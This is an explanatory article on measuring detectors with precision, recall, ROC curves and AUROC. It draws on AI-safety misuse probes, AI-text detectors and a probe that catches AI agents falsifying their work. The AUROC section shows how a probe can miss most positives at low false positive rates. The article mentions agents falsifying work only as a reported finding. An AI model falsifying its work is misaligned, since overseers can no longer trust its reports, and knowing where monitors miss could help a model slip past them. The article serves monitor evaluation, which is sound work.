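# Measuring detectors: precision, recall, ROC curves, AUROC and the false positive rate at 95% recall

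## Scores, thresholds and the four possible outcomes

A detector gives each item a score and flags the item if the score reaches a threshold. Spam filters, many blood tests and many of the systems that AI companies use to look for misuse of their models work this way. Almost every detector makes mistakes, and several standard measures describe them. Precision is the share of flagged items that should have been flagged. Recall is the share of items that should have been flagged that the detector did flag. The ROC curve plots recall against the rate of false alarms, or false positive rate, at every possible threshold. Two popular summaries of the curve are the area under it and the false positive rate at 95% recall. All of these measures are based on counts of four possible outcomes.

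### What produces the score

In a laboratory pregnancy test, for example, the laboratory measures the concentration of hCG, a hormone that the body makes in pregnancy, and reports a positive result above some cut-off. The concentration is the score. Errors occur because it is an indirect sign of pregnancy. Some tumours also produce hCG, and very early in a pregnancy there is little of it to detect.

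Detectors in AI safety use a number that a program has learned to compute, instead of a hormone level. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter for harmful requests to language models. In one version, the filter computes a raw score z from the request's text and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A large positive z gives a p close to 1, which the filter treats as a high probability of harm.

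A second kind of detector uses the model's internal state instead of the text. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products, and averages the sums over all the tokens. This takes very little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained linear and more elaborate probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Google's Gemini.

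Detectors of AI-written text are probably the kind most people have encountered, often at school. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and a free one built on the language model RoBERTa. Each gives a passage a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for passages more likely to be AI-written.

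### What the threshold adds

To turn scores into decisions, someone picks a threshold, usually written τ, and flags every item whose score s satisfies s ≥ τ. For *Reflex-Guard*, a threshold of 0.03 blocks more prompts, including more harmful ones, than a threshold of 0.50, but it risks more false alarms. The decisions depend only on the order of the scores and where the threshold falls in that order, so the units of the score don't matter. For example, since p rises whenever z rises, flagging at p ≥ 0.5 is the same rule as flagging at z ≥ 0.

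Choosing a threshold requires deciding how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms in ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on innocent questions about computer security a weight of 2. They then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of these error rates on a set of trial prompts. Other weights would have given a different threshold for the same probe and scores.

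Some detectors give a decision without a score, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues also tested this approach by asking Gemini models whether a prompt was an attack. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), researchers instead asked language models for a score, the estimated share of a document that an AI wrote, and counted the document as AI-written if that share was 0.5 or more.

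The threshold also doesn't determine what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic to the company's Claude models, and flagged exchanges go to a stronger classifier. The user sees no refusal at that point, so the probe's threshold can be set low, even if that produces many false alarms.

### The two-by-two table

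An item is a positive if it is the kind the detector is supposed to catch, and a negative otherwise. The detector either flags an item or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Item is a positive | Item is a negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Detector does not flag it** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The second word of each outcome's name gives the detector's verdict, and the first word shows whether that verdict was right. A false negative is therefore a positive item that the detector missed.

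Filling in the table requires an independent way of knowing each item's true class, and this can be the weak point of a test. Jabarian and Imas used human passages from before 2020, which a modern language model cannot have written, and Pangram flagged none of them at a threshold of 0.5. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged about 15% of original research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 at similar thresholds. Some of those flags are surely mistakes, but others may be correct, since researchers could have used AI without saying so, and nobody can tell which are which. The definition of a positive also needs care. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* distinguishes the author of the prose from the author of the ideas, and excludes AI prose with human ideas from Pangram's score.

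The standard rates are fractions calculated from the four counts. Most confusion about them is over which group belongs in the denominator.

| Measure | Fraction | Divides by | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | all positives | true positive rate (TPR); sensitivity (medicine); power (statistics) |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | all positives | false negative rate (FNR); type II error rate (statistics) |
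| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | all negatives | type I error rate (statistics); fall-out (information retrieval) |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | all negatives | true negative rate |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | all flagged items | positive predictive value (medicine) |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all four | all items | fraction correct |

Recall and the miss rate add up to 100%, as do specificity and the FPR, so one number from each pair is enough to work out the first four rows. Precision differs because its denominator includes both positives and negatives, so it depends on how common positives are, even if the detector's recall and FPR stay the same.

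### One million conversations

Suppose a company runs a detector over 1,000,000 conversations with its chatbot, 100 of which are harmful. The detector flags 95 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the benign ones.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

- Recall is 95 / 100 = 95%, which leaves a miss rate of 5%.
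- The FPR is 9,999 / 999,900 = 1%, which makes the specificity 99%.
- Precision is 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9%.
- Accuracy is (95 + 989,901) / 1,000,000, or about 99.0%.

The detector catches nearly every harmful conversation and flags 1% of benign ones, yet only about one in 106 flagged conversations is harmful. Benign conversations are so numerous that 1% of them amounts to 9,999 false positives, compared with 95 true positives. Some deployed systems have much lower false positive rates. Anthropic reports that its complete system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. At that rate, the million conversations would yield about 500 false positives.

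"1% of benign conversations raise a flag" sounds like "1% of flags are wrong", but in this example 99% of flags are wrong. Companies do confuse the two. Chechitelli, in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, gives a sentence-level "false positive rate" of around 4% for the AI-writing detector of Turnitin, a company that checks student work. He explains this as a 4% chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a human. That figure is a share of the highlighted sentences, so it is one minus precision. A student who wrote every sentence alone would want to know the share of human-written sentences that the software highlights, which can't be calculated from the 4% alone.

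### Why accuracy fails for rare targets

The detector makes 10,004 errors, for an accuracy of 99.0%. A detector that never flags anything is useless, but its accuracy would be higher, at 99.99%, because it would get all 999,900 benign conversations right and only the 100 harmful ones wrong.

The reason is visible once accuracy is split into its parts. Write π for the base rate, the share of all items that are positives. Then

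accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

With 100 positives in a million, π is 0.0001, so raising recall from 0% to 100% at a fixed FPR would increase accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the FPR, and the surest way to keep the FPR low is to flag nothing.

A detector is more accurate than one that never flags anything exactly when its precision is above 50%. Never flagging would turn each of its true positives into an error and each of its false positives into a correct answer, so the detector is more accurate only if it has more true positives than false positives. That is hard to achieve when the target is rare, and it has little to do with whether the detector is worth running. A company might, for example, be willing to read 106 conversations to find one that matters.

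People have known about this trap since the nineteenth century. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the spring of 1884 and reported that more than 95% of them were correct. Pooled over the whole period, the results were these:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 |
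| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's accuracy was 96.6%. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been 98.2% accurate. This would have scored higher because Finley had more false positives (72) than true positives (28).

Finley's forecasts were still far better than nothing. He caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, a recall of 55%, with an FPR of 72 / 2,752, or 2.6%. Later in 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the FPR from recall, which gives Finley 0.52 and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado zero. Statisticians now call this difference Youden's J, and Jabarian and Imas used it to find the best threshold for each text detector. Meteorologists also still use the term "false alarm ratio", which can cause the same confusion as Turnitin's. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*,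 a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists a false alarm ratio of 72% for the same table. This is the share of tornado forecasts that were wrong, or one minus precision, whereas the FPR is 2.6%.

Searching for documents raises the same problem. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a textbook chapter, notes that normally over 99.9% of a collection is irrelevant to any query, so a search engine could reach excellent accuracy by returning nothing. The chapter recommends precision and recall for this reason. Neither formula includes true negatives, so many easy negatives cannot raise the score of a detector that finds nothing.

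### What happens when the threshold moves

Lowering the threshold τ keeps every existing flag and may add new ones, because any item that scored at least τ also scores at least the smaller value. The counts of true positives and false positives can therefore only rise or stay the same, while the numbers of positives and negatives in the data are fixed. This means that recall and the FPR also rise or stay the same, and no change of threshold can raise one and lower the other. A threshold below every score gives 100% on both, and a threshold above every score gives 0% on both, so 100% recall alone doesn't show that a detector is good. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops, because its denominator, the number of flagged items, can grow too. In a good detector it usually falls.

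Jabarian and Imas measured both error rates at several thresholds. The table shows the FPR on human text and, after the slash, the miss rate on text by GPT-4.1, one of the four language models in the test.

| Detector | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% / 0.45% | 0.00% / 1.31% | 0.00% / 1.61% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% / 0.20% | 0.71% / 0.25% | 0.71% / 0.25% |
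| OriginalityAI | 0.27% / 11.02% | 0.11% / 16.06% | 0.11% / 21.66% |
| RoBERTa | 97.74% / 0.60% | 95.03% / 1.76% | 89.91% / 4.52% |

In every row, the FPR falls or stays the same from left to right, while the miss rate rises or stays the same, as expected. GPTZero's rates hardly change because almost none of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The RoBERTa detector misses few AI passages, but only because it flags nearly everything. Its scores cluster so close to 1 that the best threshold for Amazon reviews was 0.9972. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means something different for each detector, so comparing detectors at the same threshold is unfair.

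A small change in threshold can matter far more than it does for these products. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents, includes a linear probe that detects falsified work. With the threshold set for an FPR of 2%, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 18.9%. Either figure alone gives a poor idea of what the probe can do, because a pair of rates describes a detector at only one threshold, called its operating point. The ROC curve describes the detector as a whole by plotting the pairs at all thresholds.

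Even at a single threshold, the rates depend on which positives and negatives are in the test set. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of innocent questions about computer security, which look much more like attacks. It missed 8.6% of short, plainly worded attacks but 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

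## The ROC curve and how it is built

An ROC curve has the FPR on its horizontal axis and recall on its vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. "ROC" stands for "receiver operating characteristic", after the radar receivers whose performance the curve originally described.

### From radar to machine learning

The ROC curve's name first appears in 1953, in reports by Wesley Peterson, Ted Birdsall and their co-author Fox. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Peterson and Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, and Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. David Green and John Swets then developed a general theory of how people detect faint stimuli, especially sounds. Popular histories often credit the curve to radar crews in the Second World War, but Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve*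 (2024), a blogger's search through the early papers, found no evidence for this. British operators judged the trace on the screen by eye, and a 400-page book on faint signals, published in 1950, contains only something similar to the curve.

Psychologists needed the curve because people differ in how readily they say yes. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces from an earlier list and wrongly recognises 16% of new faces. The other recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly recognises 50% of the new ones. The first is more accurate, at 84% against 74%, but the second may have an equally good memory and simply need less familiarity before saying yes. If familiarity follows bell curves of equal width for old and new faces, both pairs of rates lie on the same ROC curve.

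Asking people how confident they are gives several points on the ROC curve in one session. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, explains that answers in the most confident category count as flags at the strictest threshold, answers in the top two categories count as flags at the next, and so on. In one study he describes, twelve radiologists rated brain scans from 136 patients on a five-point scale, which gave four useful points for each type of scan. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, had earlier argued to medical physicists for using ROC curves because, in his view, accuracy or a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values described a diagnostic test too narrowly.

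ROC analysis reached machine learning later, when Kent Spackman proposed it in 1989. In 2001, Provost and Fawcett argued in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that choosing a detector by its accuracy is unsafe when nobody knows the base rate or the costs of errors precisely, or when these change after deployment, as they do in fraud detection.

### Drawing the curve

A program can draw the whole curve in one pass over the test data:

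1. Sort the items by score, highest first.
2. Start at the bottom left, where both rates are 0%.
3. Go down the list. For a positive, move up by 1/P, where P is the number of positives. For a negative, move right by 1/N, where N is the number of negatives.

Each step lowers the threshold just far enough to flag one more item. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives an example with ten positives and ten negatives, so every step is 10 percentage points long. The table groups neighbouring items of the same class.

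| Scores | Class | Move | FPR afterwards | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.93, 0.87, 0.84 | positive | up 4 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.79 | negative | right 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.73, 0.67 | positive | up 2 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.62 | negative | right 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.57 | positive | up 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.54, 0.48 | negative | right 2 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.43 | positive | up 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.37 | negative | right 1 | 50% | 80% |
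| 0.34 | positive | up 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.28, 0.24 | negative | right 2 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.18 | positive | up 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.12, 0.09, 0.03 | negative | right 3 | 100% | 100% |

The resulting curve is a staircase. A threshold of 0.65 falls between the scores 0.67 and 0.62, so its operating point is an FPR of 10% and a recall of 60%. At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR is 30% and the recall is 70%, which is halfway along the horizontal step from an FPR of 20% to 40%.

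Provost and Fawcett count all the items with the same score before plotting the next point, because no threshold can separate them. If the detector rounded its scores to one decimal place, for example, the positive at 0.84 and the negative at 0.79 would both score 0.8. Listing the positive first would take the staircase through an FPR of 0% and a recall of 40%, and listing the negative first would take it through an FPR of 10% and a recall of 30%, but the detector could reach neither point. Counting the two items together gives a sloping line midway between those paths. A detector that gives only a yes or no, like the Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues asked for a verdict, has a single point instead of a curve.

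### Corners and the diagonal

A detector that flags nothing is in the bottom left corner, and one that flags everything is in the top right. A perfect detector, which flags every positive and no negatives, is in the top left.

Points on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right are no better than chance. Someone who flags a random 30% of the items will flag about 30% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. Peirce's score for Finley's tornado forecasts, recall minus the FPR, equals a point's vertical distance above this line. The RoBERTa text detector, which flagged nearly everything at a threshold of 0.5, is near the top right corner, only 3 percentage points above the diagonal.

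If a curve lies entirely below the diagonal, the detector tends to score negatives higher than positives. Reversing every verdict fixes this. For example, a recall of 30% with an FPR of 80% becomes a recall of 70% with an FPR of 20%. A curve that dips below the diagonal in only one region is harder to fix, because reversing every verdict would also move the parts above the diagonal below it.

### What leaves the curve unchanged

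The ROC curve depends only on how the scores order the items, so any change that preserves this order leaves the curve the same. For example, squaring all the scores in the table would not change it. ROC curves can therefore fairly compare text detectors for which a threshold of 0.5 means quite different things.

The ROC curve doesn't measure calibration, which is whether items with a score of 0.9 are positives 90% of the time. Dividing calibrated scores by 100 would make them far too low as probabilities but leave the curve unchanged. The curve also doesn't show the thresholds, so anyone who wants to use one of its points has to go back to the scores to find the threshold for it.

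Changing the base rate has no effect on the curve either, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Suppose the test set contained 100 copies of each negative in the table. Each step to the right would be a hundredth as long, but there would be 100 times as many, so the staircase would have the same shape. Precision, however, does depend on the base rate. At a threshold of 0.65, the original test set has six true positives and one false positive, for a precision of 86%. With the copies, there would be 100 false positives, and precision would fall to 6%.

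In practice, a change in the base rate often comes with a change in the kinds of items. Kramár and colleagues measured an FPR for their probe of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 6.7% on innocent security questions. In a mix of the two, at the same threshold, the FPR would be 1.3% if security questions made up a tenth of the negatives and 3.7% if they made up half. A curve from one mixture can therefore be wrong for another, even with the same probe and attacks.

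### The slope is a likelihood ratio

How steeply the curve rises at a given score depends on how much more common that score is among positives than among negatives. Write f₊(s) for the density of score s among the positives and f₋(s) for its density among the negatives. Lowering the threshold past s by a tiny amount ds adds f₊(s) ds to recall and f₋(s) ds to the FPR, so

slope at s = f₊(s) / f₋(s).

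Statisticians call the slope of the ROC curve at a given score the likelihood ratio of that score. A slope of 10 means that the score is ten times as common among positives as among negatives, and a slope of 1 means that the score is no evidence either way.

In a sensible detector, higher scores are stronger evidence, so the slope falls from left to right and the curve bulges towards the top left. Where the slope rises instead, the curve has a dent. Flach shows how easily one appears. He drew 25 positive and 25 negative scores from two bell curves and sorted them into five bins. The top bin held five positives and one negative, a slope of 5, and the next bin held thirteen positives and one negative, a slope of 13. Taken literally, this says that the highest scores are weaker evidence than the ones just below. The bell curves he drew from have no such feature, and the dent is an accident of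 sampling. (The vocabulary here is a trap: Flach calls a dent a "concavity", while mathematicians call a curve with no dents "concave".)

Some dents in an ROC curve are real. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studies detectors that guess whether a given example was in a model's training data, which is a privacy risk if the data are, say, medical records. A simple version relies on the model's error, or loss, being lower on examples it has trained on. The paper tests this version on an image classifier, with equal numbers of training images and other images. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the detector rates as most likely to be training images, only 48% were. The likelihood ratio there is 48/52, or about 0.92, so the curve starts out below the diagonal. Among the 1% with the highest loss, none were training images,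 so the slope at the far end is zero. The detector can therefore rule images out with confidence but can't confidently identify any training images.

This sort of problem can arise when negatives have more variable scores than positives, because the very highest scores may then come mostly from negatives. Swets notes that such effects are usually small and confined to the edges of the graph, but the left edge is the part that matters to anyone who needs a very low FPR.

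### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Likelihood ratios also determine the best curve that any detector could have. For an item x, which stands for everything a detector could observe about it, let

L(x) = p(x | positive) / p(x | negative).

Suppose the FPR must not exceed some limit α. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the rule with the highest recall is to flag x whenever L(x) > η, with η set so that the FPR is exactly α. (This version assumes that L varies continuously, so that such an η exists.)

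Flagging a group of similar items raises both FPR and recall, and L is the amount of recall gained per unit of FPR. For a fixed FPR, recall is highest when the groups with the highest L are flagged first. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), a physics paper, explains this geometrically. If the curve is cut into short segments, each with its own slope, arranging them from steepest to shallowest gives the highest curve.

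The proof is short. This version follows the one in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook. Judge every rule by the quantity

recall − η × FPR.

Flagging an item x changes recall − η × FPR by p(x | positive) − η × p(x | negative), which is above zero exactly when L(x) > η. The likelihood-ratio rule flags exactly the items that increase this quantity, so no rule can give a higher value. A rule with higher recall and an FPR no greater than α would give a higher value, so no such rule exists.

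Since this holds for every α, a detector that ranks items by L has the highest possible recall at every FPR. The same ranking is best at an FPR of 0.1% and at 20%, so there is no trade-off between them. Its ROC curve never falls below the diagonal, because the detector does at least as well as random flagging. The curve is also concave, meaning its slope never increases as the FPR rises.

Nobody knows L for real text or conversations, so in practice the lemma is a guide to designing detectors. Carlini and colleagues used it to design a test for whether a particular image was in a model's training data. They trained many copies of a model, some with the image and some without it, and fitted a bell curve to each group's losses on that image. To judge a new model, they compared how likely its loss on the image was under each curve. This approximate likelihood ratio identified about ten times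 as many training examples at low FPRs as earlier attacks did.

Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, proved that if thresholding a score gives a concave curve, one without dents, then no other rule based on that score can do better. A different score could still do far better. For example, a text detector that looked only at the first sentence of each essay might have a concave curve that lay entirely below the curve of a detector that read the whole essay. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, complain that everybody uses curves that aren't concave and above the diagonal, despite writing that they should be.

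### Crossing curves and coin tosses

A detector whose curve is above another's everywhere is better at any threshold. Real curves often cross, and then which detector is better depends on where on the curve it will operate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* has an example of two curves with the same area beneath them. With the FPR limited to 10%, one detector can reach a recall of 80% and the other only 50%. Carlini and colleagues found a similar reversal between two earlier privacy attacks. The attack with an accuracy of 59.5% failed completely at low FPRs, where the one with an accuracy of 53.5% caught more training examples.

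Two detectors can also be combined by tossing a biased coin for each item, using detector A with probability p and detector B otherwise. The combination has

FPR = p × FPR_A + (1 − p) × FPR_B
recall = p × recall_A + (1 − p) × recall_B.

As p goes from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from B's operating point to A's, so we can reach any point on that line by choosing p. The same method works with two thresholds of a single detector.

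The upper edge of the convex hull of the available points is like a string stretched tightly over them from the bottom left corner to the top right. Coin tosses between detectors can reach any point on this edge. Any point below it is a poor choice, because some mixture has higher recall at the same FPR. Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping only the detectors on the edge and choosing between them once the costs and the base rate are known. A detector can have higher recall than each of the others over some range of FPRs and still be redundant, because a mixture of two others has even higher recall there.

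If the operator of the deception probe in *AgentDecept* used the threshold for an FPR of 2%, where recall was 56.8%, and discarded half the flags at random, the FPR would fall to 1% and recall to 28.4%. Raising the threshold to reach the same 1% FPR gives a recall of only 18.9%. So on that test, the probe's highest scores were weaker evidence of deception than the scores just below them. This may be a real defect in the probe or an accident of the test set, and we can't tell which from these two recall figures alone. Flach warns that reordering scores to remove every dent in the ROC curve for one dataset is very unlikely to help on another.

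Random flagging also has practical problems. It would be hard to explain to a student that identical essays got different verdicts because of a coin toss, and a user whose harmful request was blocked by chance could send it again. The hull is probably more useful for checking whether a threshold is worth considering than for building a working system.

### Seeing false positive rates below 1%

On an ROC plot 10 centimetres wide, all FPRs below 1% fit into the first millimetre. Those below 0.1% fit into the first tenth of a millimetre, which is thinner than most printed lines. In the earlier example of a million conversations, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms, so a company choosing a threshold may care mostly about this part of the plot.

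A logarithmic axis solves this by giving equal width to each tenfold change, so 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as 10% to 100%. Carlini and colleagues plot the same simple attack both ways. The attack seems to perform reasonably well on linear axes, but making both axes logarithmic clearly shows that it fails at low FPRs, catching no training images at an FPR of 0.1%.

Ordinary axes can also hide successes. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of the training examples with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its curve is indistinguishable from the diagonal on ordinary axes. But at an FPR of 0.001%, its recall is about 0.1%, roughly a hundred times what chance would give, and this gap is large on logarithmic axes.

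The chance line on an ROC plot stays straight when both axes are logarithmic, but it curves when only the FPR axis is. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so Pangram's FPR of zero at a threshold of 0.5 could not appear. A logarithmic recall axis also compresses the top of the plot, so recalls of 95% and 99% nearly coincide. Plotting the miss rate instead separates them, because 5% and 1% are far apart on a logarithmic scale. Psychologists have long used axes that are stretched at both ends according to the normal distribution. Swets found that ROC curves from tasks as different as remembering smells and reading brain scans are close to straight lines on such axes.

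Recent work on safety probes focuses on the left edge of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) includes miss rates at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, where random flagging would miss 99% and 99.9% of positives. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) argues that recall at a single FPR is often too noisy, and instead measures the area under the curve between FPRs of 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic axis. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas on a linear axis it would count a tenth as much.

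## AUROC as the probability of ranking a pair correctly

The area under the ROC curve, called AUROC or often just AUC, reduces the whole curve to one number. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, random flagging gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every negative above every positive has 0. The area also has a meaning that involves neither a curve nor a threshold. Draw one positive and one negative at random. AUROC is the probability that the positive has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

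AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ × P(S₊ = S₋),

where S₊ is the score of the random positive and S₋ is the score of the random negative. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 and no ties therefore ranks four in five such pairs correctly.

### Two proofs

The quickest proof is to count squares. Flach's list of ten positives and ten negatives gave a staircase in which every step is a tenth of the plot's height or width, so the plot divides into 100 squares. Each row corresponds to the positive whose upward step crosses it, and each column to the negative whose rightward step crosses it, so each square stands for one pair. A square is under the staircase exactly when the positive's step came before the negative's, which means that the positive has the higher score.

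From left to right, the columns under the staircase are 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10 squares high. They contain 80 of the 100 squares, so the detector ranks 80 of the 100 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.80. The same argument works for P positives and N negatives, with P × N cells that each have an area of 1/(P × N).

A tied pair counts as ½ because the sloping line through its cell leaves half of the cell underneath. For example, rounding the scores of 0.84 and 0.79 to 0.8 would lower the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.795.

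The other proof uses an integral and works for a continuous score. The area under the curve is recall integrated over the FPR. Lowering the threshold past a score s by a tiny amount ds raises the FPR by f₋(s) ds, where f₋ is the density of scores among the negatives. Recall at that threshold is P(S₊ ≥ s). So

AUROC = ∫ P(S₊ ≥ s) f₋(s) ds.

AUROC is the average recall over all negatives when the threshold is set at each negative's score in turn. Recall at that threshold is the chance that a random positive reaches it, so the average is the chance that a random positive scores at least as high as a random negative. Ties have probability zero when scores are continuous, so this is the same formula as before.

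Neither proof assumes anything about the shape of the score distributions. This mattered to radiologists, who had been assuming bell-shaped distributions to estimate the area under the ROC curve. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) reports that this assumption had led some investigators to doubt ROC analysis altogether.

### Forced choices and rank tests

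Psychologists knew this result first, for the two-alternative forced-choice experiment. In each trial, a listener gets two stimuli, one with only noise and one with a faint signal in the noise, and must choose the one with the signal. Because the listener always chooses exactly one, how readily they say yes doesn't matter. Green and Swets showed that the share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve. A listener who picks the stimulus with more evidence of a signal is right whenever the signal produced more evidence than the noise did, which is the event in the formula. Green and Moses later confirmed this equality in an experiment on recognition memory.

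The link to statistics came from Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*. Statisticians already had a test, the Mann–Whitney or Wilcoxon test, for whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another. Its statistic U is the number of pairs in which the member of the first group is larger, with ties counting as half. Taking the positives as the first group,

AUROC = U / (P × N).

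There is a shortcut for computing U, which Introduction to Machine Learning's *AUC & Mann-Whitney-U Test*, a set of lecture slides, explains with a picture of stacked bars. Rank all the items together, from 1 for the lowest score upwards, and add up the ranks of the positives to get R₊. Then

U = R₊ − P(P + 1)/2.

A positive's rank is one plus the number of positives and negatives below it. Over all P positives, counting only the positives gives 1 + 2 + … + P, or P(P + 1)/2. Subtracting this from the sum of the positives' ranks leaves the number of correctly ranked pairs. In Flach's list, the ranks of the 10 positives add up to 135, and 135 − 55 = 80, as before. With this shortcut, a program can find the AUROC for a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, by sorting the scores once instead of comparing 99,990,000 pairs.

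*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) argues that the Mann–Whitney test only tests whether the AUROC is 0.5, although textbooks usually describe it as a test of whether two groups have the same distribution. In the paper's example, both groups have bell-curve scores centred on zero, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in one group and 3 in the other. Despite this difference, the AUROC averaged 0.50 over 10,000 simulated samples.

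This case shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 can still be useful. Suppose the narrow group are the negatives. A threshold of 0.3 then gives a recall of 46% at an FPR of about 0.1%, which many operators would be glad to have. The AUROC is still 0.5 because the wide group also supplies nearly all the lowest scores, which lowers the rest of the curve. Flagging items more than 0.3 from zero in either direction would do better, with a recall of 92% and an FPR of 0.3%.

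### A worked example with 109 scans

In Hanley and McNeil's example, a single reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the images, 58 were normal and 51 abnormal. The calculation of the area compares each normal image with every abnormal image, counting one point if the abnormal image has the higher rating and half a point if the ratings are the same.

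| Rating | Normal images | Abnormal images, same rating | Abnormal images, higher rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (definitely normal) | 33 | 3 | 48 | 1,633.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 46 | 282 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 44 | 270 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 33 | 423.5 |
| 5 (definitely abnormal) | 2 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| **Total** | 58 | 51 | | 2,642 |

There are 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs. The reader ranked 2,487 of them correctly and 161 wrongly, and the other 310 were ties. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the area is (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893.

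With so many ties, 0.893 is probably a little low. A reader who could rate suspicion more finely would break some of the ties, presumably more of them correctly than not. Smooth curves based on bell-shaped distributions gave 0.905 or 0.911 for the same data, depending on how Hanley and McNeil fitted them. Detectors that output many decimal places rarely have this problem, but a language model that outputs a suspicion score as a whole number from 1 to 10 might.

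The reader rated the images one at a time. The analysis pairs the ratings afterwards, and each rating enters into dozens of pairs. This takes fewer images than a real forced-choice experiment, which by Hanley and McNeil's calculation would need about 100 pairs, or 200 images, to measure the area as precisely.

### AUROC as average recall

AUROC is also the average recall over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, weighted equally, because the area under a curve over an interval of length 1 is the curve's average height. In Flach's list, the column heights correspond to recalls of 40%, 60%, 70%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 90%, 100%, 100% and 100%, which average 80%.

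The equal weighting is hard to defend for most uses. The five right-hand columns, where the detector flags at least half of the negatives, contain 48 of the 80 squares. A company screening a million conversations would never choose a threshold that flags 500,000 benign ones, but half of the weight in the average goes to thresholds that flag at least that many. FPRs below 1% together get 1% of the weight.

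A detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and a recall of zero at every FPR below 1%. This happens if 1% of the negatives score above every positive and the rest score below every positive. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a reviewer reading from the highest score down would read 9,999 benign conversations before reaching the first harmful one. AUROC is still the probability of ranking a pair correctly, since a random harmful conversation outranks a random benign one 99% of the time.

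The natural remedy is to average over only part of the curve. Statisticians call the result a partial area, and the recent measure for probes that covers FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic axis is similar. Anyone who uses such a measure has to decide which FPRs matter, which the full AUROC doesn't require.

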